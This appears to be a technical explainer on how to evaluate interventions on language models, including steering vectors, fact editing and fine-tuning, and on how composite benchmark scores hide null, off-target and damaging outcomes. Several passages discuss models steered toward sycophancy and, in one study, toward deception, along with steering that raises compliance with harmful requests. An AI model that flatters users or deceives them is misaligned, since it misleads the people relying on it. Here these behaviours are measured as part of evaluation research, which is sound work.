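# How to tell an intervention that did nothing from one that changed the wrong behaviour

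## What an evaluation of an intervention has to tell apart

An intervention on a language model is a deliberate change to the model, or to its internal activity while it runs, that is meant to change its behaviour. Researchers intervene to make models more truthful, update outdated facts, suppress dangerous answers, and learn which internal parts produce which behaviour. An evaluation then has to establish what the intervention did. Most evaluations report how much a score changed for the target behaviour, which is the behaviour the intervention was meant to change.

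Suppose a team wants to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a mistaken user. The team builds a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes, and runs a sycophancy test with and without the vector. The model agrees with the mistaken user on 60 per cent of the questions both times.

That flat score can have quite different causes. A bug may have kept the vector out of the model, or the vector may have been added at a layer where it has little effect. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards disagreement and got the largest effects at layer 8 and negligible ones at layer 24. The steering may also have been too weak. In Buchan's experiments, the model agreed with the user on about 93 per cent of sycophantic items before steering, 33 per cent at strength 1 and 9 per cent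 at strength 2, so the size of an effect depends partly on the strength the experimenter chooses.

The vector may instead have changed something that the test did not score. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering that made a model defer to the user earlier in a conversation left its praise of the user unchanged, so an evaluator who scored only praise would have reported no effect.

A model that is steered too hard stops producing sensible text, but its score on a two-option test can still look ordinary. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vector reduced Qwen 3 32B to repeating "the truth that is the truth". It treats a sycophancy rate near 50 per cent as one sign of such a breakdown, since a broken model chooses between the options more or less regardless of their content. A model that starts near 50 per cent can therefore break without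 its score changing. The paper's other model, Gemma 2 27B, started at 59.7 per cent, so a complete breakdown would have looked like a drop of almost ten points, close to the drops of 8.9 and 9.6 points from two vectors that worked.

The average can also hide opposing changes in individual items. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in many of its datasets, almost half of the items moved in the opposite direction from the one intended. The test may also have had too few questions to detect a real drop.

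The team should fix the code in one of these cases, raise the strength in another, and lower it in a third. A team that guesses wrong can do harm. For example, raising the strength of a vector that is already changing some other behaviour only changes that behaviour further.

### Steering, fact editing and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a vector of some thousands of numbers for every token, and the layer adds its own contribution before the next one takes over. That vector is the layer's activation, h. Steering replaces it with

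h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the strength. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction. Kelkar and colleagues apply this formula at one layer in the middle of the stack and at every token. For their purpose-built sycophancy vector they used a common recipe: run the model on about 2,000 two-option questions, average the activations for the sycophantic answers, and subtract the average for the honest ones. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay as they were, and without v the original model is back.

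Values of α do not carry over from one study to another. Kelkar and colleagues scale v to length one and chose strengths of 2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen, whereas Buchan leaves v at its natural length and found that the output collapsed at a strength of 4.

Geometry gives a reason to expect an intervention to change more than one behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys toy models in which an activation h is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. These models store more features than h has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. Adding αv to h shifts the reading along any other direction w by α times the dot product of v and w, which is zero only when the two are at right angles. In a trained network the features are usually unknown, so nobody can list the overlaps beforehand.

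Fact editing has a much narrower aim, which is to change one factual answer by altering a small part of the model's weights. For example, the edited model might give a new name when asked who runs a certain company. Its answers about other companies should stay the same, a property researchers call locality.

Fine-tuning resumes training on new examples. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes it from prompting, which changes only the input, and from methods that shape the output during generation. Fine-tuning includes training on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and less resource-intensive variants that train a small add-on to the model. It is the hardest of the three interventions to confine to the intended behaviour, because training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the error on the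 new examples, and that change may also affect behaviour the examples don't cover.

### Model judges, KL divergence and confidence intervals

Free text has no answer key, so evaluators often have a second language model, the judge, score it using written instructions. The judge in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores both sycophancy and coherence, and the coherence score helps show whether text with a low sycophancy score is readable. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate every answer for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. A judge from another model family re-scored a subset, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since the two models may share a bias.

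Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, show why a judge is useful and how it can fail. They asked two small models trivia questions, objected to the answers, and counted how often a model abandoned a correct one. Searching the reply for the right answer undercounted this by about 18 and 24 percentage points, because a model often mentions the right answer while giving it up. Their judge did better, but its first run reported no wrong answers because the program reading its verdicts searched for the word CORRECT, which also appears in INCORRECT. With this bug, hardly any intervention could have changed the accuracy score.

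A different kind of measure needs no judge. Before each token a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such set of probabilities, P, lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all tokens x. It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they diverge. If steering turns an even choice between "yes" and "no" into 70 to 30, the divergence is about 0.08 with natural logarithms. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a divergence that rose from 0.019 at the weakest steering strength to 0.303 at the strongest. Random directions of matched strength gave 0.011 and 0.181, more than half as much. KL divergence is therefore good evidence that an intervention changed the output, but it is a poor guide to which behaviour changed, because it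 measures the size of the change without showing its direction or which tokens it affected.

Every score also comes from a limited number of items, and a different sample of items would give a slightly different score. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. When a result shows no change, the width of that range matters more than its centre. In the opening example, 100 questions per run give a difference of zero with an interval from −14 to +14 points, assuming the runs are independent samples. With 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to about four points either way. A drop of nine points, the size that Kelkar and colleagues found on Gemma, falls outside the narrower interval but well within the wider one.

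### The possible verdicts

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to measure efficacy and specificity. Efficacy is how far the target behaviour moved in the intended direction, and specificity is how far everything else stayed the same. Measuring specificity requires scores for a set of other behaviours, called the panel.

| | Other behaviours: no change that matters | Other behaviours: at least one changed | Other behaviours: too imprecise to say |
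|---|---|---|---|
| **Target moved as intended** | Specific success | Success with side effects | Success, specificity undetermined |
| **Target stayed roughly where it was** | Null | Off-target | Undetermined: null or off-target |
| **Target too imprecise to say** | Undetermined | Undetermined: side effects or off-target | Undetermined |

Here, a side effect is a change in another behaviour that accompanies a real change in the target behaviour. An off-target intervention changes another behaviour but leaves the target about the same. The table has no separate row for interventions that move the target the wrong way, because a signed score shows this immediately.

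To conclude that an intervention made "no change that matters", the evaluator has to decide how large a change must be to matter. The evaluator has to set this threshold, called the equivalence margin, before seeing the results, and then use an equivalence test to check whether the change lies within it. A non-significant difference alone is not enough to put a result in the null cell.

A flat sycophancy score can only rule out the top row, and only if the test was large enough. A vector that never entered the model and one that was too weak both fall in the null cell, and telling them apart requires a separate delivery check. If rises on some items cancel out falls on others, the evaluator has to look at what the rising items have in common. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, 200 of the 300 test items offer the options "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree", so a vector that only favours the letter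 A would look like a change in sycophancy. The study therefore repeated the test with the options in reverse order and recorded the shift towards the letter separately. Garbled text is harder to classify. Loss of coherence is a change in another behaviour, which suggests the off-target cell, but a sycophancy score for unreadable text doesn't measure sycophancy, so the safer verdict is undetermined until someone has tried a weaker setting.

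Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, report a real case that is hard to classify. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards deception and had a judge rate the replies from 1 to 10. The deception rating stayed within 1.4 points of its baseline on one set of test scenarios and within 1.3 on another, which they describe as flat. But the steering clearly affected the model. When they asked it whether a transcript was deceptive, its answers on one of these sets shifted by up to about a third of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. On the same set, the judge's coherence rating fell to 2.96 and 4.12 at the two strongest settings.

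This looks like an off-target result, but without a margin and an interval, "undetermined" seems the fairer label. The 1.4-point change that counts as flat here is 16 per cent of the distance from 1 to 10, and each rating averages only 24 replies. Ong and colleagues, with up to 1,920 replies behind each estimate, report a median significant side effect of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, or about 8 per cent of its range at most. A change of 16 per cent would be a large effect in their study.

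The results of Ong and colleagues also suggest how common each outcome is. They built vectors for all 67 behaviours in three models, and 15, 15 and 20 of these vectors failed to shift their own target reliably, so such failures are common. The vectors that did work had roughly 22 to 33 side effects each, so few changed only their target, at least when so many behaviours were measured. The study measured side effects only for vectors that had passed the test on their own target, so it cannot show which of the failed vectors were null and which were off-target.

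### Where the logic comes from

Experimental psychologists faced this problem long before anyone steered a language model. They cannot assume that people read the text they are given, so many studies include manipulation checks, which are questions that test whether people took in the treatment. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) re-examines a media-literacy experiment from 2020. The treated group was given ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions. About 82 per cent got each question right at the first attempt, but only 66 per cent got all three. If some of the treated people never took in the tips, the average effect over the whole group understates the effect on those who did.

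Such checks can also be wrong. People pass by guessing or fail because they misread the question, and Nakamura and Imai estimate that the share who absorbed the tips is higher than 66 per cent. Dropping everyone who failed doesn't solve this, because the checks come after the treatment and those who pass may differ from the control group in other ways. Work on language models has an advantage here because an engineer can compare h with h' directly to see whether αv is there, but this doesn't show whether the later layers use it.

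A check for the intended change is more informative alongside a check for an unintended one. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI adviser, and rank them again. For half of the people, the adviser matched its speaking style to their personality (the style manipulation). Independently, for half of them, it tied its arguments to their job, age, household and values (the context manipulation). Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far the adviser had adapted to their way of communicating and how far it had drawn on their personal situation. The changes in these two indices, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were as follows.

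| | Style manipulation | Context manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Style index** | 0.51 [0.11, 0.91] | 0.00 [−0.40, 0.40] |
| **Context index** | −0.35 [−0.74, 0.03] | 2.18 [1.80, 2.56] |

The matched contrasts measure each manipulation's effect on its own index. They were 0.51 for style and 2.18 for context, which shows that participants noticed both manipulations. The crossed contrasts measure each manipulation's effect on the other index, to test whether it changed only what it was meant to change. The context manipulation's crossed contrast was 0.00, as the researchers wanted. The style manipulation's was −0.35, which is not statistically significant (p = .068), but the interval extends to −0.74, a larger change than the 0.51 change in its own index. These results indicate that the style manipulation had its intended effect, but they don't establish whether it also made the advice seem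 less personal.

In the matched contrasts, the context manipulation raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent. With the style manipulation, the share rose from 40.8 to 53.3 per cent, but this difference did not survive correction for the number of outcomes tested. Participants noticed the style manipulation and model judges found it in the transcripts, so the weaker result is unlikely to mean that the manipulation wasn't delivered. Both manipulations also shortened the conversations by about one message, which Rahman and colleagues report and adjust for.

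In medicine, an evaluation also has to establish whether the trial could have detected an effect. The US drug regulator's guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. When a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it does. To find out which, the guideline recommends adding a third group that takes a drug already known to work.

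Such a group is a positive control. Aamir and Bin Adil used one when they looked for a direction in a model's activations that predicts whether it is about to abandon a correct answer. They found none strong enough to use, but the same procedure perfectly separated prompts with an objection from prompts without one, so it can find a direction. This control was easy, though, because prompts with an objection are longer and laid out differently, and the procedure could still miss a fainter difference. A positive control best supports a null result when its own effect is about as small as the effect being tested for.

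## How one headline score hides the difference

Many studies report success as a single headline score that combines efficacy and specificity. This makes methods easy to rank, but very different outcomes can receive the same score. The formula determines which outcomes those are.

### The harmonic mean in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark for steering a model towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it answers ordinary instructions. A judge model gives each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2: C for how well it expresses the concept, I for its relevance to the instruction, and F for its fluency. The Overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

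O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any mark is 0, O is 0. The table compares this with an ordinary average of the same marks.

| What the intervention did | C | I | F | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Expressed the concept and ruined the text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Fluently changed another behaviour | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Partly expressed the concept, with some damage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
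| Clearly expressed the concept, with some damage | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| Clearly expressed the concept, with no damage | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An arithmetic mean would give an unsteered answer 1.33, the same score as an answer that clearly expresses the concept but is somewhat damaged. The harmonic mean corrects this by giving zero to any answer without the concept, however good it is otherwise. But it also gives zero to ruined text, so a zero could mean the intervention was either too weak or too strong.

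An intervention that does nothing gets the same marks as one that fluently changes another behaviour, so no formula based on those marks could separate them. AxBench scores only two side effects, relevance and fluency, and an answer can stay relevant and fluent while flattering the user or repeating a falsehood.

Averaging over many answers hides more. A single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average below 1 means that some answers scored zero. The difference-in-means vector, made by subtracting one average activation from another, averaged 0.239 across the benchmark, while prompting, the best method, averaged 0.894. At least 76 per cent of the vector's answers must therefore have scored zero, but the average doesn't show which mark was responsible.

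The missing information matters most when someone has to adjust the strength. Wu and colleagues found that relevance fell steadily as they raised the strength, whatever the method. Overall is low at both ends because C is 0 at low strength and I approaches 0 at high strength. Someone who sees only a low Overall score at one strength can't tell whether to raise or lower the strength.

The formula also magnifies the judge's errors. If an answer is fully relevant and fluent, changing its concept mark from 0 to 1 moves Overall from 0 to 1.5. To check the AxBench judge, five people marked 30 steered answers each, and the judge's marks had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs. The people agreed with each other about as well, at 0.57. With agreement at this level, many single marks could easily have been different.

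The Overall score also depends on whether a study averages across answers before or after taking the harmonic mean. Suppose half the answers get marks of 2, 0 and 0, and the other half get 0, 2 and 2. Every answer scores zero, so the average Overall score is zero. But each of the three marks averages 1 across the answers, and the harmonic mean of those averages is 1. A study that averages first can therefore report a moderate success when no answer succeeded.

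### Half marks for doing nothing in RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of a city, person or word inside the model while leaving its other attributes alone. For example, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researchers replace part of its activation for Paris with the matching part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part holds the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". They then make the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak", and it should still answer "French".

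Cause is the percentage of prompts on which the target attribute changes as intended, and Isolation is the percentage on which the other attributes stay the same. The RAVEL score is their arithmetic mean:

score = ½ (Cause + Isolation)

An intervention that does nothing gets a Cause score of about 0 and an Isolation score equal to the model's ordinary accuracy. Huang and colleagues selected prompts that Llama2-7B answers well, and its accuracy ranges from 94.3 to 97.1 per cent across the five entity types. The intervention would therefore get a headline score of about 48, the average of Cause and Isolation.

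On entities held out from training, the eight methods scored between 39.5 and 60.1. The two lowest, at 39.5 and 40.5, scored worse than no intervention would have. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features of which few are active at once, scored 48.6, and a method based on linear probes scored 48.8. Both scores are within about a point of the score for no intervention.

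The breakdown by attribute is even more revealing. Distributed alignment search is a method that learns which directions in the activation to replace. These are its results for verbs, with a harmonic mean added for comparison.

| Attribute to be changed | Cause | Isolation | RAVEL score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 12.0 | 90.3 | 51.2 | 21.2 |
| Pronunciation | 19.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 32.0 |
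| Past tense | 92.0 | 11.9 | 52.0 | 21.1 |
| Third-person singular | 85.8 | 13.6 | 49.7 | 23.5 |

All four scores are close to 50, but the intervention on definitions rarely did anything, while the one on past tenses nearly always changed its target and usually changed the other attributes too. The method doesn't half work on any of the four attributes, but its averages over them, 52.3 for Cause and 51.3 for Isolation, make it look as if it does.

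A harmonic mean, also common in work on fact editing, would be zero for an intervention that did nothing. But it is 21 for both definitions and past tenses, so it still can't distinguish a weak intervention from an indiscriminate one.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, still averages the same two parts as the original benchmark. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes a training target with the same split. The model should give the new answer to prompts about the attribute being changed and its original answer to prompts about other attributes. Leaving the model unchanged always meets the second requirement, so a simple remedy is to report an unedited model's score beside the others.

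Subtracting side effects from the main effect can also give different outcomes the same score. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a judge to compare steered with unsteered answers. The target effect is how often the steered answer puts more emphasis on the intended value, the spillover is the same figure averaged over the other values, and the headline score is the target effect minus the spillover. An intervention that changes nothing gets 50 − 50 = 0, and one that raises every value equally might get 80 − 80 = 0. A more serious problem is that a vector that leaves the target at 50 and pushes the others down to 30 gets +20, the same score as a vector that raises the target to 70 and leaves the others at 50. By the definitions used here, the first is off-target and the second is a specific success.

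### SteerScope

The largest recent comparison of steering methods, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), shows how often such overlaps arise in practice. It introduces SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics, and applies it to 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. One metric measures how well the answers express the target concept, eleven measure side effects, and the other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

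They also report the AxBench-style Overall score and its parts. The table shows how much selected methods changed these scores on English prompts, compared with the unsteered Gemma-2-9B. Each score runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| AUSteer | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| StepODESteer | +0.11 | −0.22 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
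| SSV | +0.19 | −0.70 | −0.26 | +0.06 |
| Fixed prompt | +1.45 | −0.51 | +0.03 | +0.98 |
| Tailored prompt | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +1.03 |

The random control is a vector computed after shuffling the labels on the training examples, so it carries no information about the concept. AUSteer, which adjusts a few selected components of the model, has much the same results as this control. SSV, a vector learned by training, also has an Overall change close to zero, but it lowered the answers' relevance by about a third of the scale. Someone reading only the last column would conclude that all four activation interventions failed in the same way.

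Overall barely falls when SSV damages answers, because of the zero rule. Most unsteered answers don't contain the concept and already score zero, so a loss of relevance can't lower them further. For the same reason, choosing each method's strength by its Overall score, as Yang and colleagues did, gives little protection against damage when the method rarely expresses the concept.

The Overall score also hides differences between successful interventions. The fixed prompt tells the model to bring in the concept even where it makes no sense, while another model wrote a tailored prompt for each concept. The two approaches differ by only 0.04 in Overall, but the fixed prompt expressed the concept more strongly and lost over ten times as much relevance as the tailored prompts.

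#### How eleven side effects can cancel

Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side-effect metrics into one composite score. The metrics cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following of formatting instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For each metric, they take the change from the unsteered model, count it as positive if performance got worse, and divide it by the metric's range. They average the results over concepts and then over the eleven metrics. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten per cent of the range.

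The best-known result is for A-PSR, which intervenes at every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A composite of 0.12 could come from a 12 per cent loss on every metric, or from a 66 per cent loss on two metrics and no loss on the other nine.

Because the changes keep their signs, gains on some metrics also offset losses on others. Suppose a vector makes the model refuse less often in general, so that it complies with 20 per cent more of the harmful requests and refuses 20 per cent fewer of the harmless ones. The composite counts the first change as +0.20 and the second as −0.20, so they cancel and a large change in refusal adds nothing to the score.

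Effects can also cancel out between concepts, since a vector for one concept may raise a test score that a vector for another lowers. Some weak interventions did improve the smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

Taking the absolute value of each change would keep increases and decreases from cancelling out. It would also turn random variation into apparent side effects, so an intervention that did nothing would score above zero. The random control's score could show how far above zero that would be.

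#### Prompting and the trade-off

SteerScope's central finding is that, on both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt also had a larger composite side effect. On the Overall score alone, A-PSR beat the tailored prompt, gaining 1.18 points compared with 1.03 on the English prompts for the larger model. The two results are compatible because A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly but also did more damage. Which method is better depends on how much damage the user can accept.

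Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights to test whether the finding depended on weighting the eleven metrics equally. When every set of weights was equally likely, no other method beat the tailored prompt on both counts in 99.8 per cent of draws for the smaller model and 99.9 per cent for the larger. When the sampling favoured sets that concentrate the weight on a few metrics, the figures fell to 88.6 and 92.1 per cent. The finding therefore mostly held under the harder test, since concentrated weights leave the least room for gains and losses to cancel.

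The ranking of methods is less stable. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each side-effect metric and compared the rankings. Agreement was mixed on the smaller model and generally better on the larger one. The exception was refusal of harmless requests, whose ranking correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. A method that looks safe by one measure can therefore look harmful by another. Yang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may already do so badly on some tests that steering can't lower its score much, which can also make real damage look like no change.

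### Better arithmetic in the wrong language

A score with only one part can also mislead. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) examines a method for improving mathematical reasoning in many languages. The method's premise is that language-specific activity in a model's middle layers interferes with reasoning. It estimates the directions that distinguish one language from another, weakens them in the middle layers, and strengthens them again near the output.

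They tried 37 versions on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school-level problems in each of 11 languages. They measured accuracy, language fidelity (the percentage of answers in the language of the problem) and joint accuracy (the percentage that were both correct and in that language).

| Setting | Accuracy | Language fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
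| Ten directions edited (highest accuracy) | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction edited (highest joint accuracy) | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The most accurate version gained almost three points, but nearly 12 per cent of all its answers were correct answers in the wrong language, up from 0.2 per cent before the intervention. The model had become worse for someone who asks in Thai and needs an answer in Thai.

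Punglia and colleagues then got similar gains without editing the activations. They left each problem in its own language but gave the worked examples and the cue for the answer in English or Chinese. On nine languages, the English version raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 1.78 points and cut fidelity by 64.71 points. The Chinese version raised accuracy by 3.42 points and cut fidelity by 95.45 points. So changing the language is enough to produce a gain of this size, although this doesn't prove that it explains the gain from the edit.

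The length limit may also explain some of the extra correct answers. In the intervention experiments, answers had to fit in 512 tokens, and 78.8 per cent of the unedited model's answers in Telugu reached that limit. English usually needs fewer tokens than Telugu, so the model may have had room to finish more of its answers in English.

Editing a single direction looks better, with a joint accuracy gain of 1.6 points and almost no loss of fidelity in the best of 37 versions. Only three versions improved joint accuracy at all, and Punglia and colleagues picked the best one on the same problems they used to score it. They say the gain needs to be confirmed on new problems.

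Joint accuracy is also a composite, but it is useful here because it counts the answers that do what the user asked. It has to be calculated from the individual answers, because if 65.75 per cent are correct and 80.58 per cent are in the right language, the joint figure could be anywhere between 46.3 and 65.75 per cent. Accuracy and fidelity still have to appear beside it, since a fall in joint accuracy could come from worse arithmetic or a change of language.

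### What a composite needs beside it

A composite score is still useful for choosing a steering strength automatically. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept, and 500 concepts are too many to check by eye. Choosing by concept expression alone would often select a strength that wrecks the text, while choosing by fluency alone would mean not steering at all. The Overall score gives a reasonable compromise. Fixing one score in advance also stops researchers from picking whichever metric makes their own method look best.

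A shared score also lets others challenge a ranking. AxBench reported that sparse autoencoders steer poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reran the benchmark with a better procedure for selecting and labelling the features, and the autoencoders scored close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on. Without a shared score, it would have been hard to tell whether the method had improved or the test had changed.

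*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) scores each concept by its highest Overall score across intervention strengths. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even when no strength works. Wu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the strength on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half.

A report should give the final score alongside the change in each of its parts from the unsteered model at the chosen strength, and include scores for an unedited model and a random control. It should list each side-effect metric separately, with its sign. For a score with a zero rule, the share of answers that got zero on each mark shows whether the concept was missing or the text broke down. These figures are the minimum needed to interpret a composite score, and a later section sets out a full report.

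Some recent studies already report part of this. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which introduced A-PSR, gives the concept, relevance and coherence scores alongside the combined one. *Steerable by Design* (2026) goes further by keeping the concept score separate and combining only relevance and fluency, using a harmonic mean. An intervention that did nothing then gets 0 for the concept and 2 for quality, while one that expressed the concept but ruined the text gets 2 and 0. But an intervention that changed a different behaviour and kept the text fluent also gets 0 and 2, so distinguishing it from one that did nothing requires measurements beyond these scores.

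## Checking that the intervention was delivered, and at what strength

An unchanged score means little until the evaluator knows that the intervention reached the model. A delivery check tests this without using the target score. The table lists five such checks in the order to run them, because if one fails, the later results are meaningless.

| Check | Faults it catches |
|---|---|
| The server reports the expected model | Answers from a different model |
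| Strength zero reproduces the base model exactly | Steering code that alters the model by itself |
| Activations or weights differ by the expected amount | Code that never runs, or acts at the wrong layer, token, sign or size |
| Output probabilities move on neutral prompts | A change that is too weak, or that later layers ignore |
| The training objective or the edited prompt responds | Training data with nothing to teach, or an edit that failed |

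### From the server to the output

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned a model to answer in a shorter, plainer style and compared many versions of it. Han's test program reached each version through a port-forward, which links a port on the local machine to a remote server. If the link still points to another project's model, the server returns a success code and the program records the wrong model's answers without any error. For a social-bias benchmark, Han guarded against this by checking that the server's model name matched the expected one before recording any data.

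Han skipped this check in a separate test of how often the model volunteered investment warnings. The program for that test took the model's name from its own settings, so it would have recorded the expected name whichever model answered. Two versions of the model were run through the same local port, with nine minutes between the runs. Someone probably redirected the connection in between, but Han can't prove it from the records and reports these results as unverified.

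Once the right model is running, adding the steering code at strength zero should leave the model's outputs exactly the same. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model with emotion directions while it judged earthquake damage from photographs. Before any analysis, the researchers confirmed that the output scores were bit-for-bit identical with the code at strength zero and without it. This rules out the possibility that the code changes the outputs even when it applies no steering, for example by converting the activations to another numerical format.

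Some steering methods are designed so that setting the strength to zero doesn't reproduce the base model. The method in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) first removes the activation's existing component along the steering direction, so zero strength leaves the activation neutral along that direction instead of unchanged. COAST, a method discussed in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), sets the activation's cosine similarity with a direction to a chosen value. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical, and setting it to zero still changes the activation. For these methods, the baseline has to be a run that skips the steering code.

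Outputs can also vary between runs of an unchanged model. When Han re-tested one version, its rate of stereotyped answers changed by 0.013 percentage points within the same session and by 0.098 points on different hardware. Repeats like these show how much variation to expect without any intervention.

Code that never runs also passes the zero-strength check, so the evaluator must then compare activations at the strength the study will use. On the same text, h' − h should equal αv at the chosen layer and tokens, and activations in earlier layers should not change. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) also saves the exact change inserted into the model, including rounding. Rounding matters because models often run at low numerical precision, where a small addition to a large number can disappear.

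The sign of the intervention needs checking too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes a sign error in steering code for a toy model that made a real effect appear to be exactly zero. The toy model's outputs can't fall below zero, so steering in the wrong direction can leave them unchanged. A test on a known case exposed the error.

For fine-tuning and fact editing, the equivalent is to compare the weights before and after. Only the parts the method was supposed to change should differ.

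Comparing a model's next-token probabilities with and without a change inside the model, on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour, shows whether the change affects what the model writes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) switched off sets of features and measured the KL divergence from the unaltered model. The divergence was 0.11 for a set that affected the behaviour under study and almost zero for random sets.

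The neutral-prompt check suits steering and broad fine-tuning. A good fact edit shouldn't change the model's responses to neutral prompts, so the evaluator should instead run the exact prompt used to make the edit. If the model doesn't give the new answer to that prompt, the edit failed, and there is no point in testing other wordings.

### Training data with nothing to teach

A fine-tuning run can finish normally, change the weights and still teach the model almost nothing. Han's first run used 2,992 records and barely changed the model's behaviour, because the target answers closely resembled what the model already wrote. Han then rebuilt the data, enforcing the intended style when generating the target answers, and kept all the training settings the same.

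The second run used only 519 records. On 637 held-out prompts, the share of answers with bullet points fell from 97.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. So the amount of training data is poor evidence of whether a fine-tuning run was strong enough to test.

The final training loss, which measures the model's error on the target answers, could also have been misleading. If the targets resemble the model's own output, the loss is low from the start, so a low final loss can be mistaken for successful training. It is more informative to also measure the loss before training and compare the targets with the base model's answers to the same prompts.

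Han reports a similar gap between instruction and effect during data generation. Telling the model not to write in Chinese did not reduce the stray foreign characters in its Korean answers, but blocking those characters during generation cut the share of affected answers from 17.1 per cent to zero.

### Steering vectors that are mostly noise

A steering vector built from too few examples, or from inconsistent ones, can point in an arbitrary direction even if the code passes its checks. If steering with such a vector has no measurable effect, we can't conclude anything about how easily the model can be steered.

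*Same recipe, different curves*, a blog post by bamdad, reports that steering Mistral-7B towards or away from formal language hardly changed its formality score at any strength, which looked like resistance. To test the vector, bamdad rebuilt it from random subsets containing 70 per cent of the examples. The cosines between the rebuilt vectors were −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so the direction sometimes reversed from one subset to another. A sentiment vector for the same model had a cosine of 0.95 in the same test, and steering with it did change the model's sentiment.

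The second problem with the formality test was that the unsteered model already scored 4.83 on a scale that bamdad gives as 0 to 5. Steering towards formality could barely raise the score, so only the attempts to lower it were informative.

Mistral's noisy vector also looked safe. It lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, only from 0.58 to 0.53, while Qwen2.5-7B's vector at the same strength cut that model's accuracy to zero. Someone who measured only side effects would have rated Mistral's vector the best of the three that bamdad compared.

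Overlapping subsets are a lenient test of stability. Even if the differences between paired examples were pure noise, the averages from two random 70 per cent subsets would have a cosine of about 0.7, because the subsets share about 70 per cent of their examples. With 90 per cent subsets, the cosine would be about 0.9.

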